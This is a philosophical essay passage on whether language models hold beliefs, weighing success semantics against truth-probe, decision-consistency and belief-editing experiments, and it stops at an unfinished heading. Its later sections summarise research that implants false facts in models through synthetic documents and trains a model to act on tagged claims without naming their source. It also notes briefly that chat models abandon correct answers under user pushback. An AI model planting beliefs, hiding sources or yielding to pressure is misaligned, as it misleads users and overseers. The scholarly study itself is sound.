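Amir is having dinner in an unfamiliar town and wants to get home that night. He asks a chatbot when the last train leaves. It has no web access, so it answers 23:12 based on what training stored in its weights. He reaches the station at 23:05 and catches the train.

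The desire and the walk to the station are both Amir's. After reading the answer, he also believes that the last train leaves at 23:12. Success semantics can therefore explain how he got home without attributing anything to the chatbot. But some state T inside the chatbot led it to write "23:12". The proposal is to use T in place of his belief in the explanation. T and Amir's desire together cause his walk, and the walk succeeds if a train leaves at 23:12.

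Counting users' success as the model's own would repair two faults of a pure predictor. Amir needs to catch a train, so an answer that only matched what people write about the station would have failed him if the timetable had changed. Users also have varied desires, which a predictor lacks. One wants to photograph the last train, another lives beside the line and wants to know when the noise will stop, and a third wants to miss the train as an excuse to stay the night. The answer "23:12" serves them all if the last train leaves then, and it is hard to think of another condition under which it would.

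Now suppose Amir had read the time from a printed timetable on the restaurant wall. The printed time would have led to the same belief, the same walk and the same train, and it would have served the photographer and the neighbour just as well. The argument for T applies equally to the printed time, yet nobody thinks that a timetable believes anything. A timetable has content of a sort, since it is wrong if the last train leaves at 22:50, but it has that content because a railway company printed it for passengers who know how to read it. Users' success shows at most that T has content of this sort.

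The chatbot would have to use T in more ways to be more than a timetable. If Amir wants to know whether he has time for dessert, he has to do the arithmetic himself when he uses a timetable. The chatbot can do it for him, and if T guides that answer too, T plays part of the role that Amir's own belief would play. A journey planner on a phone also does a little of this, so the difference is one of degree.

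Whose success it is matters more. Suppose Amir had asked a waiter who believed the train left at 23:12 and wanted him to catch it. Telling Amir the time is the waiter's own act, and it fulfils the waiter's desire if the train leaves then. If a chat model wants Amir to get home, its answer succeeds in the same way, and the success is the model's own. If it wants only his approval, or nothing at all, his catching the train is not a success for the model.

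Counting users' success as the model's own therefore seems either unnecessary or insufficient. The way to avoid this dilemma is to deny that a signal has content only if whatever produces it wants something.

### Content from the receiver's side

The philosopher Ruth Garrett Millikan denies this. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains her view with the honeybee's dance. A bee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and the bees that watch fly off to look for it. They find it if the dance's features correspond to the nectar's location. Bees have gone on dancing because the watchers often found food this way, so the dance is about where the nectar is, even if the dancer has no wish to inform anyone.

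Whyte's principle puts the belief, the desire and the action in one agent. Millikan lets one creature produce a signal and another, the signal's consumer, act on it. She also relies on a history of such actions, whereas Whyte relies on what an agent wants.

Millikan treats language similarly. Speakers keep using a form of words, and hearers keep responding to it, because doing so is useful to both. A statement's function is to give the hearer a belief, even on occasions when it fails to do so. Grindrod applies this to language models. Their training text records people using sentences for such purposes, and the purposes affect which words appear where. So the function of a sentence helps to explain why a model produces it, whereas it would not help to explain why ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand. Grindrod concludes that a model's outputs can be meaningful without any intention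 behind them.

This does more to explain the content of the sentence Amir read than the content of T. Amir is the consumer of the sentence, but the consumer of T is the later part of the network that chooses the words. Amir's success could give T its content only if training had preserved states like T because travellers caught their trains. Pretraining preserved T because it lowered the loss, although earlier travellers' successes contributed indirectly by keeping people writing about train times.

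Grindrod agrees about pretraining. He imagines a model trained on an elaborate invented language whose expressions refer to nothing. The model would predict that language well too, so next-token training doesn't plausibly give a model's internal states a function directed at the world. He also doubts that later training could give them one, because he thinks it adds little to what models can do. That view is less plausible now than it was in 2024, because developers now train agents at length on checkable tasks. Still, the most developed consumer-based defence of language models applies to their outputs and doesn't claim that the models have beliefs.

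Grindrod's other argument comes from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who used "consumer" in a different sense. Evans divided the users of a name into producers, who deal directly with the thing named and can add information about it, and consumers, who rely on what the producers have contributed. Everyone alive is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Station staff are producers for the 23:12, and Amir becomes one when he is standing on the platform. The chatbot can only be a consumer, but consumers still use the name meaningfully. Evans also required speakers to intend to take part in the practice of using the name, but Grindrod drops that requirement.

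Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, also look to the community. In their example, Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which says that he proved arithmetic incomplete, and repeats it in a text message. The message is false because the proof was Gödel's, but it is still about Peano, even though Luke's one substantive belief about Peano fits Gödel instead. Luke's word refers to Peano because he got it from a community whose use of the name goes back to the man. A model's words would refer for the same reason if the model belonged to such a community. Mandelkern and Linzen find no convincing argument that it doesn't, but they leave the matter open. They also set aside the question of whether the model itself refers to anything.

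Their argument supports the claim that the answer Amir read was meaningful, but not the claim that the chatbot believed it. We can infer less about a speaker from its words when it needs to know less for those words to refer.

### Libraries and librarians

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, ask how much can be explained about a model without attributing beliefs to it. A library passes on what authors meant without having the beliefs and intentions that a librarian has. For example, if a page that mentions Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, the copies still refer to him, although nobody meant to make them.

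Models also write new sentences that no author meant. Lederman and Mahowald argue that these can still inherit meaning, because a model writes intelligible text as a result of being trained on intelligible text. A model trained on gibberish would presumably write gibberish. So writing new sentences isn't enough to show that a model has beliefs of its own, since a station's departure board also displays new sentences when a train is delayed, and it has no beliefs.

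Invented names are harder for the library view to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for that person and give facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who joined the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, though probably nobody had used it for him before.

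The user's intentions might connect the name to Robespierre, but Lederman and Mahowald reply that the name would still have referred to him if a random process had produced the same prompt. They find an appeal to the reader more promising, but wind can form equally readable words in sand, and those words mean nothing. The simplest explanation may be that the model intends the name to refer to Robespierre. On Dennett's view of belief, which Frankish applied to ChatGPT, this is evidence that the model has beliefs and intentions.

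The evidence is modest, because it consists of only one such exchange and the assumption that models would succeed at a harder version. But it doesn't depend on whether anyone uses the answer successfully, since the name "Marion Starlight" would refer to Robespierre even if every reader guessed Danton. The evidence depends on what the model does with the name, including how it would answer further questions about Marion Starlight, and a timetable does nothing comparable.

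### Could the answer have no meaning at all?

Some philosophers think even the comparison with a timetable is too generous. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have a literal meaning on an occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and that language models have none. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Her hearers can see what it is and naturally take her to be talking about the cricket bat, yet what she said seems false, so her intention must have fixed what she meant. If a model produced the same words with no intention, nothing would settle which kind of bat they were about.

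Another of their examples resembles Amir's case. Someone asks how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, and Sita tells them to take the F train to West 4th Street. She remembers where the train goes and wants to answer sincerely. Hattiangadi and Schoubye claim that a language model has no memories of these places, only information about which tokens tend to occur together. Its directions can still be useful, because readers treat them as if a competent speaker had written them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result "ersatz" meaning. On this view, both the meaning and the success in Amir's case would be entirely his.

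Part of this argument rests on a doubtful account of how models work. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about. That is roughly true of what enters the network, but Grindrod explains that a transformer then revises each word's list based on the surrounding words. The claim about missing memories is also hard to reconcile with the maps of real places that Gurnee and Tegmark found in models' activations.

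Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a better argument, in which they imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights as one trained on ours. They conclude that models aren't sensitive to meaning. But Mandelkern and Linzen could accept the example, since they hold that two speakers can be alike inside and still refer to different things because their words have different histories. The example does rule out finding the meaning in the weights alone.

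The most direct reply is that meaningful words don't need a believing speaker. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept this for photocopies, because a copier preserves what the author meant. But a station's loudspeaker system can assemble "The 23:12 is running nine minutes late" from recorded words, and even if nobody ever intended that particular sentence, it would be strange to call it meaningless. One could trace its meaning to the general intentions of whoever installed the system, but a chatbot's makers have such intentions too.

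Whichever side is right, the answer's meaning doesn't make T a belief. If the answer is meaningful, that isn't enough for belief, because a loudspeaker can produce meaningful sentences without having beliefs, and if it isn't, Amir supplied the meaning himself.

### When the user writes back

When Amir corrects a chatbot, it can also revise advice that depended on the error. Suppose he passes the station before dinner, sees on the departure board that the last train leaves at 22:50, and tells the chatbot. It can then work out an earlier arrival time and advise him to skip dessert. If he corrected the printed timetable with a pen, he would change only that entry.

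Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, lists five things that such a correction requires:

- information about the thing in question has to get in;
- something has to register the mismatch;
- the check must not simply repeat the original error;
- the correction has to be specific enough to act on;
- it has to be able to improve the output in time.

Amir's message can meet all five conditions. It would not be a check if he had got 22:50 from a second chat with the same model. It would be too vague if he wrote only "that's wrong", and too late if he wrote from an empty platform at 23:05. Reynolds attributes the ability to make corrections to the whole arrangement of model, user and tools, not to the model alone. Without saved notes, the correction is lost when the conversation ends.

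Amir's success or failure affects the model's states only if he reports it, and then only as text in its input. People who catch their train have little reason to write back, so most successes probably go unreported.

Chat models also abandon correct answers when a user objects without giving a reason, so a model's acceptance of a correction doesn't show that T is about trains. A better test would vary the evidence separately from the user's insistence. One user might mention calmly that the board shows 22:50, while another repeats a half-remembered 22:50 in capital letters. If the model gave more weight to the board, and then revised everything that depended on the time, it would be treating its answer as something that could be wrong about the trains. This would distinguish it substantially from a timetable, although a model that had learned to imitate sensible advisers might pass the same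 test.

### Keeping the models that people use

Users' success can also have a slower effect. Travellers who miss their trains may give up on a chatbot, and the company may replace it with a more reliable one. This is a form of selection by consequences, which Millikan's theory requires, but it acts on whole models and has very little influence on a state like T.

Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 users, and 200 of them ask when the last train leaves. If it gets half of these times wrong, it misleads 100 people, and if a tenth of them leave, the company loses ten users. A slightly more flattering tone that persuaded one user in a thousand to stay would keep 100. Reynolds similarly describes engagement figures as slow feedback that is hard to trace to a particular error. Companies can get faster feedback by training on users' ratings, but users often rate an answer before they can find out whether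 the train time was right.

It is also unclear what selection would preserve. Bees inherit the machinery for dancing from bees whose dances worked. If a company trains the next model from scratch, that model doesn't inherit T. Only the company's methods and perhaps some of its data carry over, so the new model has to form its own state from its training text.

### When a right answer doesn't help

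The proposal assumes that people generally succeed when the model is right. Bean, Payne, Parsons and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, a controlled trial with 1,298 people and ten medical scenarios. Each participant had to name conditions that might explain a scenario and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three chat models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source.

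| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group. Some left out details the model needed, and some didn't use its correct suggestions. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The participants were also judging written scenarios, not their own symptoms.

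Suppose a model correctly suggests that a sudden headache may come from bleeding around the brain, but the user is convinced it is a migraine and stays at home. If the user's success determined whether the model's state was true, that state would be false, which is absurd. Success can also follow a wrong answer, since a model that mistakes the bleeding for meningitis will still send the patient to hospital.

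Someone who counts users' success as the model's own can reply, as Papineau does for a single person, that a true belief guarantees success only if the other beliefs involved are also true. Here, the user's belief about the migraine was false. They can add that if the user ignored the answer, the model's state caused no action for us to judge. Both replies allow a correct answer to count as true even when the user fails. But the other beliefs now belong to the user. To set aside the user's failure, we also have to know whether the user understood the answer and what it meant, which is what users' success was supposed to explain.

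Relying on how users typically fare would be worse. A company could then change what a model's states were about without changing its weights, by redesigning the app so that patients described their symptoms more fully. A timetable printed so small that most passengers misread it still gives the right time for the last train. When the models in the trial were tested without users, they named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time, and only states inside the models can explain that result.

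## Do models' estimates guide their choices as beliefs would?

A model that names the right illness has some state that tracks the illness, but so does a good reference book. For that state to be a belief, success semantics also requires it to influence the model's own choices. If a model puts the chance of heart disease at 70 per cent, that estimate would have to affect whether it diagnoses the disease, as Ruth's belief about the bridge affected where she walked. Researchers can test whether it does, and some of the tests don't require knowing the model's goals.

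### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubted that behaviour alone would reveal a model's beliefs. Economists find out what people think by offering them bets, but a model can't collect its winnings, and it may not care about money anyway. On the other hand, researchers can read and edit every number inside a model, which nobody can do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore suggest looking for an internal representation of truth, some way in which the model marks a sentence as true or false and uses the mark in working out what to write. Such a representation is more like belief the better it meets four conditions:

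- Accuracy: it is mostly right about settled facts that the model has had a chance to learn.
- Coherence: if it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it marks "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence makes no difference.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way for sentences about cities, plants and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on it, as one relies on a belief, to produce its output.

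Of Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions for belief, use is the closest to success semantics. An internal state could meet the other three without affecting what the model does. Herrmann and Levinstein also expect a model to do better at its tasks, whatever they are, when a state that meets the condition of use changes from false to true. A model whose task is to deceive people needs true beliefs as much as one whose task is to inform them.

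Their condition is looser than Whyte's principle, though, because it allows the output to be a forecast of the next token. The state W, which raises the probability of "cool water" in advice about burns, could meet this condition even if it is about what people recommend rather than what helps burns. Accuracy doesn't rule out this reading either, because what competent people recommend on settled questions is usually right.

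### Truth probes and the unreliable uncle

The computer scientists Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes to classify sentences as true or false from a model's activations. In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30b, a base model from Meta. They trained each probe on several topics, such as animals and inventions, and tested it on a topic that wasn't in its training data. The probes classified between 69 and 97 per cent of the sentences correctly, depending on the topic and the layer of the network.

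They then tried negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half were true, so guessing would have scored about 50 per cent.

| Test sentences | Probes trained mostly on plain sentences | Probes also trained on a set of negated sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts, plain | 81–83% | not tested |
| Scientific facts, negated | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies, plain | 72–77% | not tested |
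| Companies, negated | 43–56% | 57–63% |

In the second column of results, the probes still did poorly even though their training data included the plain versions of the test sentences. They had probably learned some property that correlates with truth in plain sentences, such as being true and containing no "not".

Another method, by Collin Burns and colleagues, doesn't need anyone to label sentences as true or false. It trains a probe on pairs made up of a sentence x⁺ and its negation x⁻. The probe gives each a number p between 0 and 1, and training reduces this penalty:

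$$\big(1 - p(x^+) - p(x^-)\big)^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is small when the two numbers add up to 1, and the second is small when one of them is close to 0. But a probe can get a perfect score by giving 1 to every sentence without a "not" and 0 to every sentence with one. At the last layer of LLaMA 30b, Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did almost exactly this, giving an average of 0.97 to sentences without a "not" and 0.04 to sentences with one. Across all their attempts, accuracy was between 50 and 57 per cent.

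Better training data can fix the problem with negation, but a related problem is harder to fix. Researchers can label only sentences whose truth is settled, and nearly all the true ones are also widely believed and appear in textbooks. A probe that detected whether textbooks assert a sentence would do just as well on them as one that detected truth.

A probe might always be right without detecting the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices using only an uncle's advice. The uncle is always wrong, so when he expects a price to rise, the forecaster predicts a fall. The forecasts are accurate and all their information comes from the uncle, but they are the opposite of what he believes. The uncle buys the shares he expects to rise, and loses money. A probe is like the forecaster because it is trained to be accurate and can transform whatever information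 is in the activations.

To learn what a person believes, we have to find out which of their states affect their choices. Researchers can do this with a model by editing its activations. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions and found that large models were strongly sensitive to truth. When they pushed activations along directions they had found with probes, the models' behavior reliably changed. Coherence was only moderate, but training probes on varied data produced directions that worked across subjects.

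This largely answers the worry about the uncle, because the model's behaviour depends on the same directions that the probe reads. But it's still unclear what those directions are about, since a push that makes a model answer "false" instead of "true" may have changed a state about the world or a state about how people answer. The test proposed for the coding agent's state N would be a stronger test, because it requires one edit to change what the agent does in several tasks, each time in the way that suits that task's goal.

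### Stated probabilities and medical decisions

Another approach compares a model's stated probabilities with its choices, without examining its internals. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, gave chat models descriptions of patients. In one conversation, the model stated the probability that a patient had a certain condition. In a separate conversation, it decided whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The researchers also had data, hidden from the model, on who was ill.

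If the probability a model states is its real belief, it should meet two conditions. First, it should reflect everything the model has worked out about whether a patient is ill that is relevant to the decision. Suppose a model gives each of a thousand patients a 30 per cent chance of heart disease and diagnoses half of them. If 30 per cent were its whole belief, about 30 per cent of each group would turn out to be ill. If instead 45 per cent of those it diagnosed and 15 per cent of the others are ill, its choices must have depended on information that the stated probability left out.

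Second, its choices should shift with the probability. Let q_a(p) be the share of patients for whom the model makes choice a after stating probability p. Let d_a be how much more valuable that choice is when the patient is ill than when the patient is well. Then, for any two stated probabilities p and p′ with p below p′:

$$\sum_a q_a(p)\, d_a \;\le\; \sum_a q_a(p')\, d_a$$

For example, let d be 1 for diagnosing, 0.5 for deferring and 0 for ruling out. If the model makes these choices for 10, 30 and 60 per cent of patients respectively when it states a low probability, the sum is 0.25. If the shares are 60, 30 and 10 per cent when it states a high probability, the sum rises to 0.75, as it should for a model that acts on its estimates.

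Neither condition requires anyone to know how bad the model considers a missed diagnosis. A cautious doctor and a bold one may treat a 30 per cent risk differently, but once we know that both put the risk at 30 per cent, we learn nothing more about who is ill from what either chooses. For the second condition, Yamin and colleagues search for values of d that would make the sum rise, and the model fails only if none exist. They also allow for a model that chooses partly at random. But they assume that what the model values doesn't vary with the patient's description, since otherwise one could explain any pattern by supposing that the model likes diagnosing the patients it diagnoses.

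The researchers tested four language models in four settings. Two settings used real data on heart disease and diabetes. The other two, on fever and crying in children, used cases generated from probability models built by a pediatrics expert. To measure how much the language models' stated probabilities left out, the researchers predicted whether each patient was ill, first using the stated probability alone and then using it together with the language model's choice. The table gives the percentage by which adding the choice reduced the prediction error.

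| Model | Average over the four settings | Lowest and highest setting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9 | 0.9 and 9.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1 | −3.5 and 22.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2 | −0.1 and 18.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2 | 5.0 and about 30 |

All sixteen combinations of model and setting failed a strict statistical test of the first condition, so no model's stated probability contained all the information that its choices revealed. But for three of the models, the average shortfall was small. The average shortfall was largest in the heart disease cases, at 16.3 per cent, and smallest in the fever cases, at 2.1 per cent.

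The models did better on the second condition. In nine of the sixteen combinations, choices clearly moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose. In six, choices may not have moved between some levels of probability, and one, Llama 4 Scout on fever, violated the condition.

A model could pass both tests even if its stated estimates differed from its internal ones. Suppose it halves every estimate before stating it, giving 30 per cent when its internal estimate is 60. The stated figures carry the same information as the internal ones, and the model's choices still shift with them, so it passes. An observer would conclude only that it diagnoses at lower risks than most doctors do. The example of the bareheaded woman raised the same difficulty, because a change in the supposed belief can make up for a change in the supposed desire. Yamin and colleagues prove that their two conditions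 are all that one can test in this way without knowing what the model values. They describe a pass as closer to failing to refute the stated belief than to proving it.

### One estimate behind many choices

One way to separate a model's estimate from its values is to tell it what to value. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, did this partly with bets. A bet might win r points if an event happens and lose one point if it doesn't. With probability p, the expected gain is:

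$$p\,r - (1-p)$$

A bet that wins r points if an event happens and loses one point if it doesn't has a positive expected value when the event's probability is above 1/(r + 1). A bet that wins four points is therefore worth taking if the event is more than 20 per cent likely. Smolin and Wilder put the same choice in two other ways, by stating the 20 per cent threshold outright and by saying that a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm.

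They used three kinds of problem: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, who is the hidden werewolf in a party game, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher result. Each model gave sixteen answers for each of 500 cases in every setting. Three were judgements of probability and thirteen were decisions. Smolin and Wilder then looked for a single number z, between 0 and 1, that would account for all of a model's answers about a case. For a yes-or-no decision j, their formula was:

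$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes})}{1-P(\text{yes})} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

The numbers α and β describe how the model tends to handle that kind of decision, and z is its supposed degree of belief about the case. If it has such a belief, an observer should be able to infer z from some of the answers and predict the rest. For the most capable models, these predictions ordered cases correctly between 80 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Weaker models were much less predictable. Allowing two numbers per case instead of one made no detectable difference.

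For the best models, the answer to one direct question about probability had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. The models also differed in how well they followed the stated odds. Weaker models often needed a higher probability before acting when the choice was framed as a bet, but the strongest largely did not. This test would expose a model that halved its estimates before stating them, because it would accept bets that looked bad by its own stated figures.

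This fits the criterion better than a single medical decision does, because one inferred estimate predicts choices under different payoffs. But changing the payoffs changes only how much each kind of mistake matters. The model would make the same decisions if its estimate were about what the patient's record will say rather than the patient's kidneys.

Models can do well on such tests and still hold inconsistent probabilities. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measured this with the sure-loss bets from Ramsey's argument for the laws of probability. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B answered 14 questions for each of 100 combinations of a stock and a day. A bettor could have made an average profit of about 0.2 per cent of the amount staked, and at least 1 per cent in six of them. Rounding could explain no more than 0.005 per cent. Yamin and colleagues also found inconsistencies, and models that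 did well on their decision tests didn't necessarily do well on consistency. People's probabilities are inconsistent too, and nobody concludes that people have no beliefs, but inconsistency makes it harder to say exactly how strong a belief is.

### Choices and the reasons given for them

A model's choices can follow a pattern that its explanations don't describe. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked chat models to choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software and to name the feature that mattered most. They described each option by four features, such as a drug's safety and efficacy, each rated low, medium or high. They used 400 problems of each type to estimate how much weight each model gave to each feature, then used the weights to predict its choices in 100 new problems.

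The predictions were right 80.4 per cent of the time, but the model named the feature with the greatest estimated influence in only 61.0 per cent of cases. Some mismatches occurred where the top features had nearly equal influence. In the quarter of cases where one feature's influence stood out most, the model named a different feature only 11 per cent of the time.

Freedman and Toni also examined 314 cases in which the feature the model named differed from the one estimated from its choices. Removing the estimated feature from the descriptions changed the model's choice in 59 per cent of these cases, while removing the named feature changed it in 36 per cent. The model's choices were therefore better evidence of what influenced them than its own account was.

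They call the pattern "superficial belief", after a view that believing something is a matter of stable outward behaviour. In success semantics, though, the weights look more like desires. The prompt gave the safety of each drug, and the researchers inferred how much the model cared about safety. The experiment therefore adds to the evidence that models' choices reflect fairly stable priorities, but it provides less evidence about whether facts stored in their parameters guide those choices.

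### Facts that researchers put there

Researchers can test the role of stored facts by putting false ones into a model and watching what changes. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with claims such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F, rather than the usual 350°F. In their most successful method, another model wrote 40,000 documents that took the false claim for granted, including news articles and textbook passages. The researchers then trained a chat model, Llama 3.3 70B, to predict the text of these documents, mixed with ordinary web pages.

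They then gave the model tasks in which the claim mattered but wasn't mentioned, such as writing software for an oven, describing safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimating what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. Except for the most absurd claims, the models generally acted on what the documents had taught them. The models also mostly kept to the claim when another model argued against them over four turns, or when the prompt warned that they had just learned something false. Models that had only read the claim in a prompt also used it in their tasks, but often dropped it when challenged.

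This bears on whether models act on facts that outcome training never tested. The models learned the false claim that cakes should be baked at 450°F purely by predicting text, and no reward had depended on using it, yet it guided their work on several unfamiliar tasks. Under success semantics, the state behind this therefore counts as a false belief about baking, just as the state about ulcers would if it guided the choice of medical tests. However, the experiment used a judge model to assess whether each answer fitted the false claim, rather than testing the answers by baking cakes.

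Absurd claims had less consistent effects. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. If a state guides a model in one task but not in another, it is unclear what the model believes, as it would be with a person who behaved this way.

Slocum and colleagues also used probes. An ordinary truth probe classified most of the implanted claims as true. A stricter probe, trained to pick out false claims that researchers had implanted, still identified all but the most plausible. That may not show disbelief, because invented documents differ from ordinary text in other ways that the probe may have detected.

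Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a single small model, Qwen3-8B, to believe any claim that appears in a special tag in its prompt. By "believe" they mean only that the model behaves as if it believes the claim. They trained it on documents about thousands of false claims, with each document preceded by its claim in the tag, and then tested it on claims it hadn't seen. On simple questions, it acted on the claim without mentioning the tag 86 per cent of the time, up from 9 per cent before training.

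They next added reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for acting on the claim and never naming its source. The measured rate of belief rose further, but Sutradhar and Roger trusted the measure less because they had trained the model to do well on it. Success semantics gives another reason for caution, since the claims in this training were false and the model earned its reward by agreeing with the tag. By Whyte's principle, a state that helped it do this would be about the tag's contents, even though the model had learned to talk as if the state were about the world.

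They therefore also examined the model's activations for signs of doubt, using a method that translates them into words. After training, words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared far less often than in the original model with the same claims. This suggests the model wasn't privately rejecting the claims, but it doesn't show whether the model took them as facts or as instructions it had learned not to question.

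### Who is making the choice?

All the models that made choices in these experiments were chat models, and they chose because someone asked them to. In the strongest models, an estimate about a patient plays much of the role that a doctor's belief would. It predicts the model's decisions under several sets of payoffs, and the model can report it fairly well, though it is less clear which system has the belief.

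Wilder asks in *do llms have beliefs* whether the believer is the model itself, the model with a particular system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), or the model with a whole conversation. Smolin and Wilder tried to measure the difference by having two models reason about each case several times and asking repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers about a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Estimates given after one piece of reasoning still helped to predict choices made after another, but usually less well than choices made after the same one. The frozen weights seem to supply a common starting point, and each conversation then leads to its own estimate.

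A further difficulty is that a base model could pass the same tests by imitation. Suppose its input is a transcript in which a careful doctor puts the risk of heart disease at 70 per cent and is about to choose a treatment. The model should predict a decision that fits the estimate, because careful doctors usually act on their estimates. If the doctor in the transcript ignores his own figures, a good prediction will reproduce that too, and the decisions will fail the tests. The model has predicted well in both cases, so the results reflect the doctor in the text.

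Researchers could look for a single state about the patient that helps the model predict both doctors, and then edit it. If the careful doctor's decisions changed to fit the edit and the careless doctor's stayed as erratic as before, the model would be keeping the patient's condition separate from each doctor's judgment of it. That would be strong evidence that the model represents the patient within the story. The model would still not have made a decision of its own, because the edit would have changed only its forecast of what the doctors do next.

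## Does the poor fit count against the models or against the criterion?

Success semantics implies that a base model that predicts a doctor's decisions has no belief about the patient, because none of the model's own choices depends on the patient's health. But the theory is disputed, and a faulty theory of belief could easily be wrong about an unusual case. Philosophers developed the main objections to success semantics with people and animals in mind, years before ChatGPT appeared. If those objections succeed, the conclusion about base models might fail too.

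### A glass glued to the table

According to Whyte's principle, acting on a true belief is sure to succeed. In 1994 the American philosopher Robert Brandom objected that ignorance can make an action fail just as error can. Suppose a thirsty man reaches for a glass of water, and everything he believes about the glass is true, but he doesn't know that somebody has glued it to the table. He never thought about glue, so he had no false belief about it, yet he fails to get his drink.

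Whyte replied that people who act also believe that nothing is in the way, and this belief is false when there is glue. Nanay argues that the reply fails whichever way Whyte defines the extra belief. If it is meant to be a belief that people must have before they will act, the reply fails because people can act without it. They only need to lack the belief that there is an obstacle, and they often try things that they think have only a chance of working. If it is instead whatever belief would guarantee success if true, the principle becomes trivial, because adding "and this will work" to any set of beliefs makes the truth of the whole set guarantee success, whatever the other beliefs are about.

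Dokic and Engel (2004), in *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated*, say instead that beliefs about obstacles are implicit. Someone who sees rain through the window is in a position to know that their eyes are working, even if the thought never occurs to them. Similarly, lifting a glass puts someone in a position to know that nobody has glued it down. They need not have checked for glue first or, in an example from the philosopher John Perry, had any opinion about the strength of gravity.

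González de Prado Salas points out in *Still Unsuccessful* (2018) that this covers the wrong cases. The theory requires the person who fails to have a false belief. But someone who can't lift the glass has no grounds for thinking that nothing is holding it down, so by Dokic and Engel's definition he doesn't have that belief even implicitly.

A coding agent can be in the same position as the thirsty man. Suppose the agent is right that the shop's function returns nothing for an empty list. It writes the correct line to repair the page, but the disk is full and the change is lost. The agent has failed even though its state N was accurate.

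A base model escapes the objection. If it gives "Canberra" a high probability and "Canberra" comes next, the forecast has succeeded, and no outside obstacle, such as glue or a full disk, can prevent that. The strict principle works better for a base model's forecasts than for almost any human action, but it also gives those forecasts content that is only about text.

### Separating a belief from its background

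González de Prado Salas argues that even if people did have beliefs ruling out every obstacle, we still couldn't work out what any single belief is about. In his example, a cook believes that the water in a pot is boiling. The cook puts in some pasta, which will cook properly only if it isn't rotten, and uses the water to set a thermometer to 100°C, which works only if the water isn't too salty. Both actions depend on the water boiling, but both also depend on the air pressure, because water boils at a much lower temperature when the pressure is very low. Comparing the two actions therefore doesn't isolate the boiling. A third action might not depend on the pressure, but it could share some other condition with the first two. Nothing ensures that the actions a person is disposed to perform will ever separate what the belief is about from all of these conditions.

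The formula that narrowed Ruth's belief to a bridge makes things worse here. Write P for the circumstances in which the water is boiling, and O_D for those in which nothing obstructs the action that desire D leads to. Then:

$$S(B,D) = P \cap O_D \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \bigcap_D S(B,D) \;=\; P \cap \bigcap_D O_D$$

Each new desire brings in its own obstacles, so the cook's belief would be that the water is boiling, the pasta is fresh, there is little salt, and so on without end. We could avoid this by counting every circumstance in which at least one action would succeed, which means taking the union of the sets instead of their intersection. With enough actions, the rotten pasta and the salt then drop out. But the same rule would give the wrong result for Ruth. The tunnel, the ferry and the leaning tree each served two of her three desires, so her belief would be true if any of them were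 at the mill. To know which rule to use, we would already have to know which conditions are obstacles and which are part of what the belief is about.

The problem is most serious for agents that can do only a few kinds of thing, such as animals and young children, but it affects adults too. Somebody in the eleventh century could have perfectly good beliefs about chairs without being able to imagine what to do with one in zero gravity.

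The Othello program OLIVAW is more exposed to this problem than a coding agent is. But the three tasks that N guided all required a working computer, so N may still be partly about the computer. A fourth task, in which the agent used N to explain the function to a student, would help, because the explanation would be correct even if the computer had broken down. The content of N is about as uncertain as the content of the cook's belief, and in the same way. If that uncertainty is a reason to deny that the agent has beliefs, it is also a reason to deny that the cook does.

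### Weaker versions of the principle

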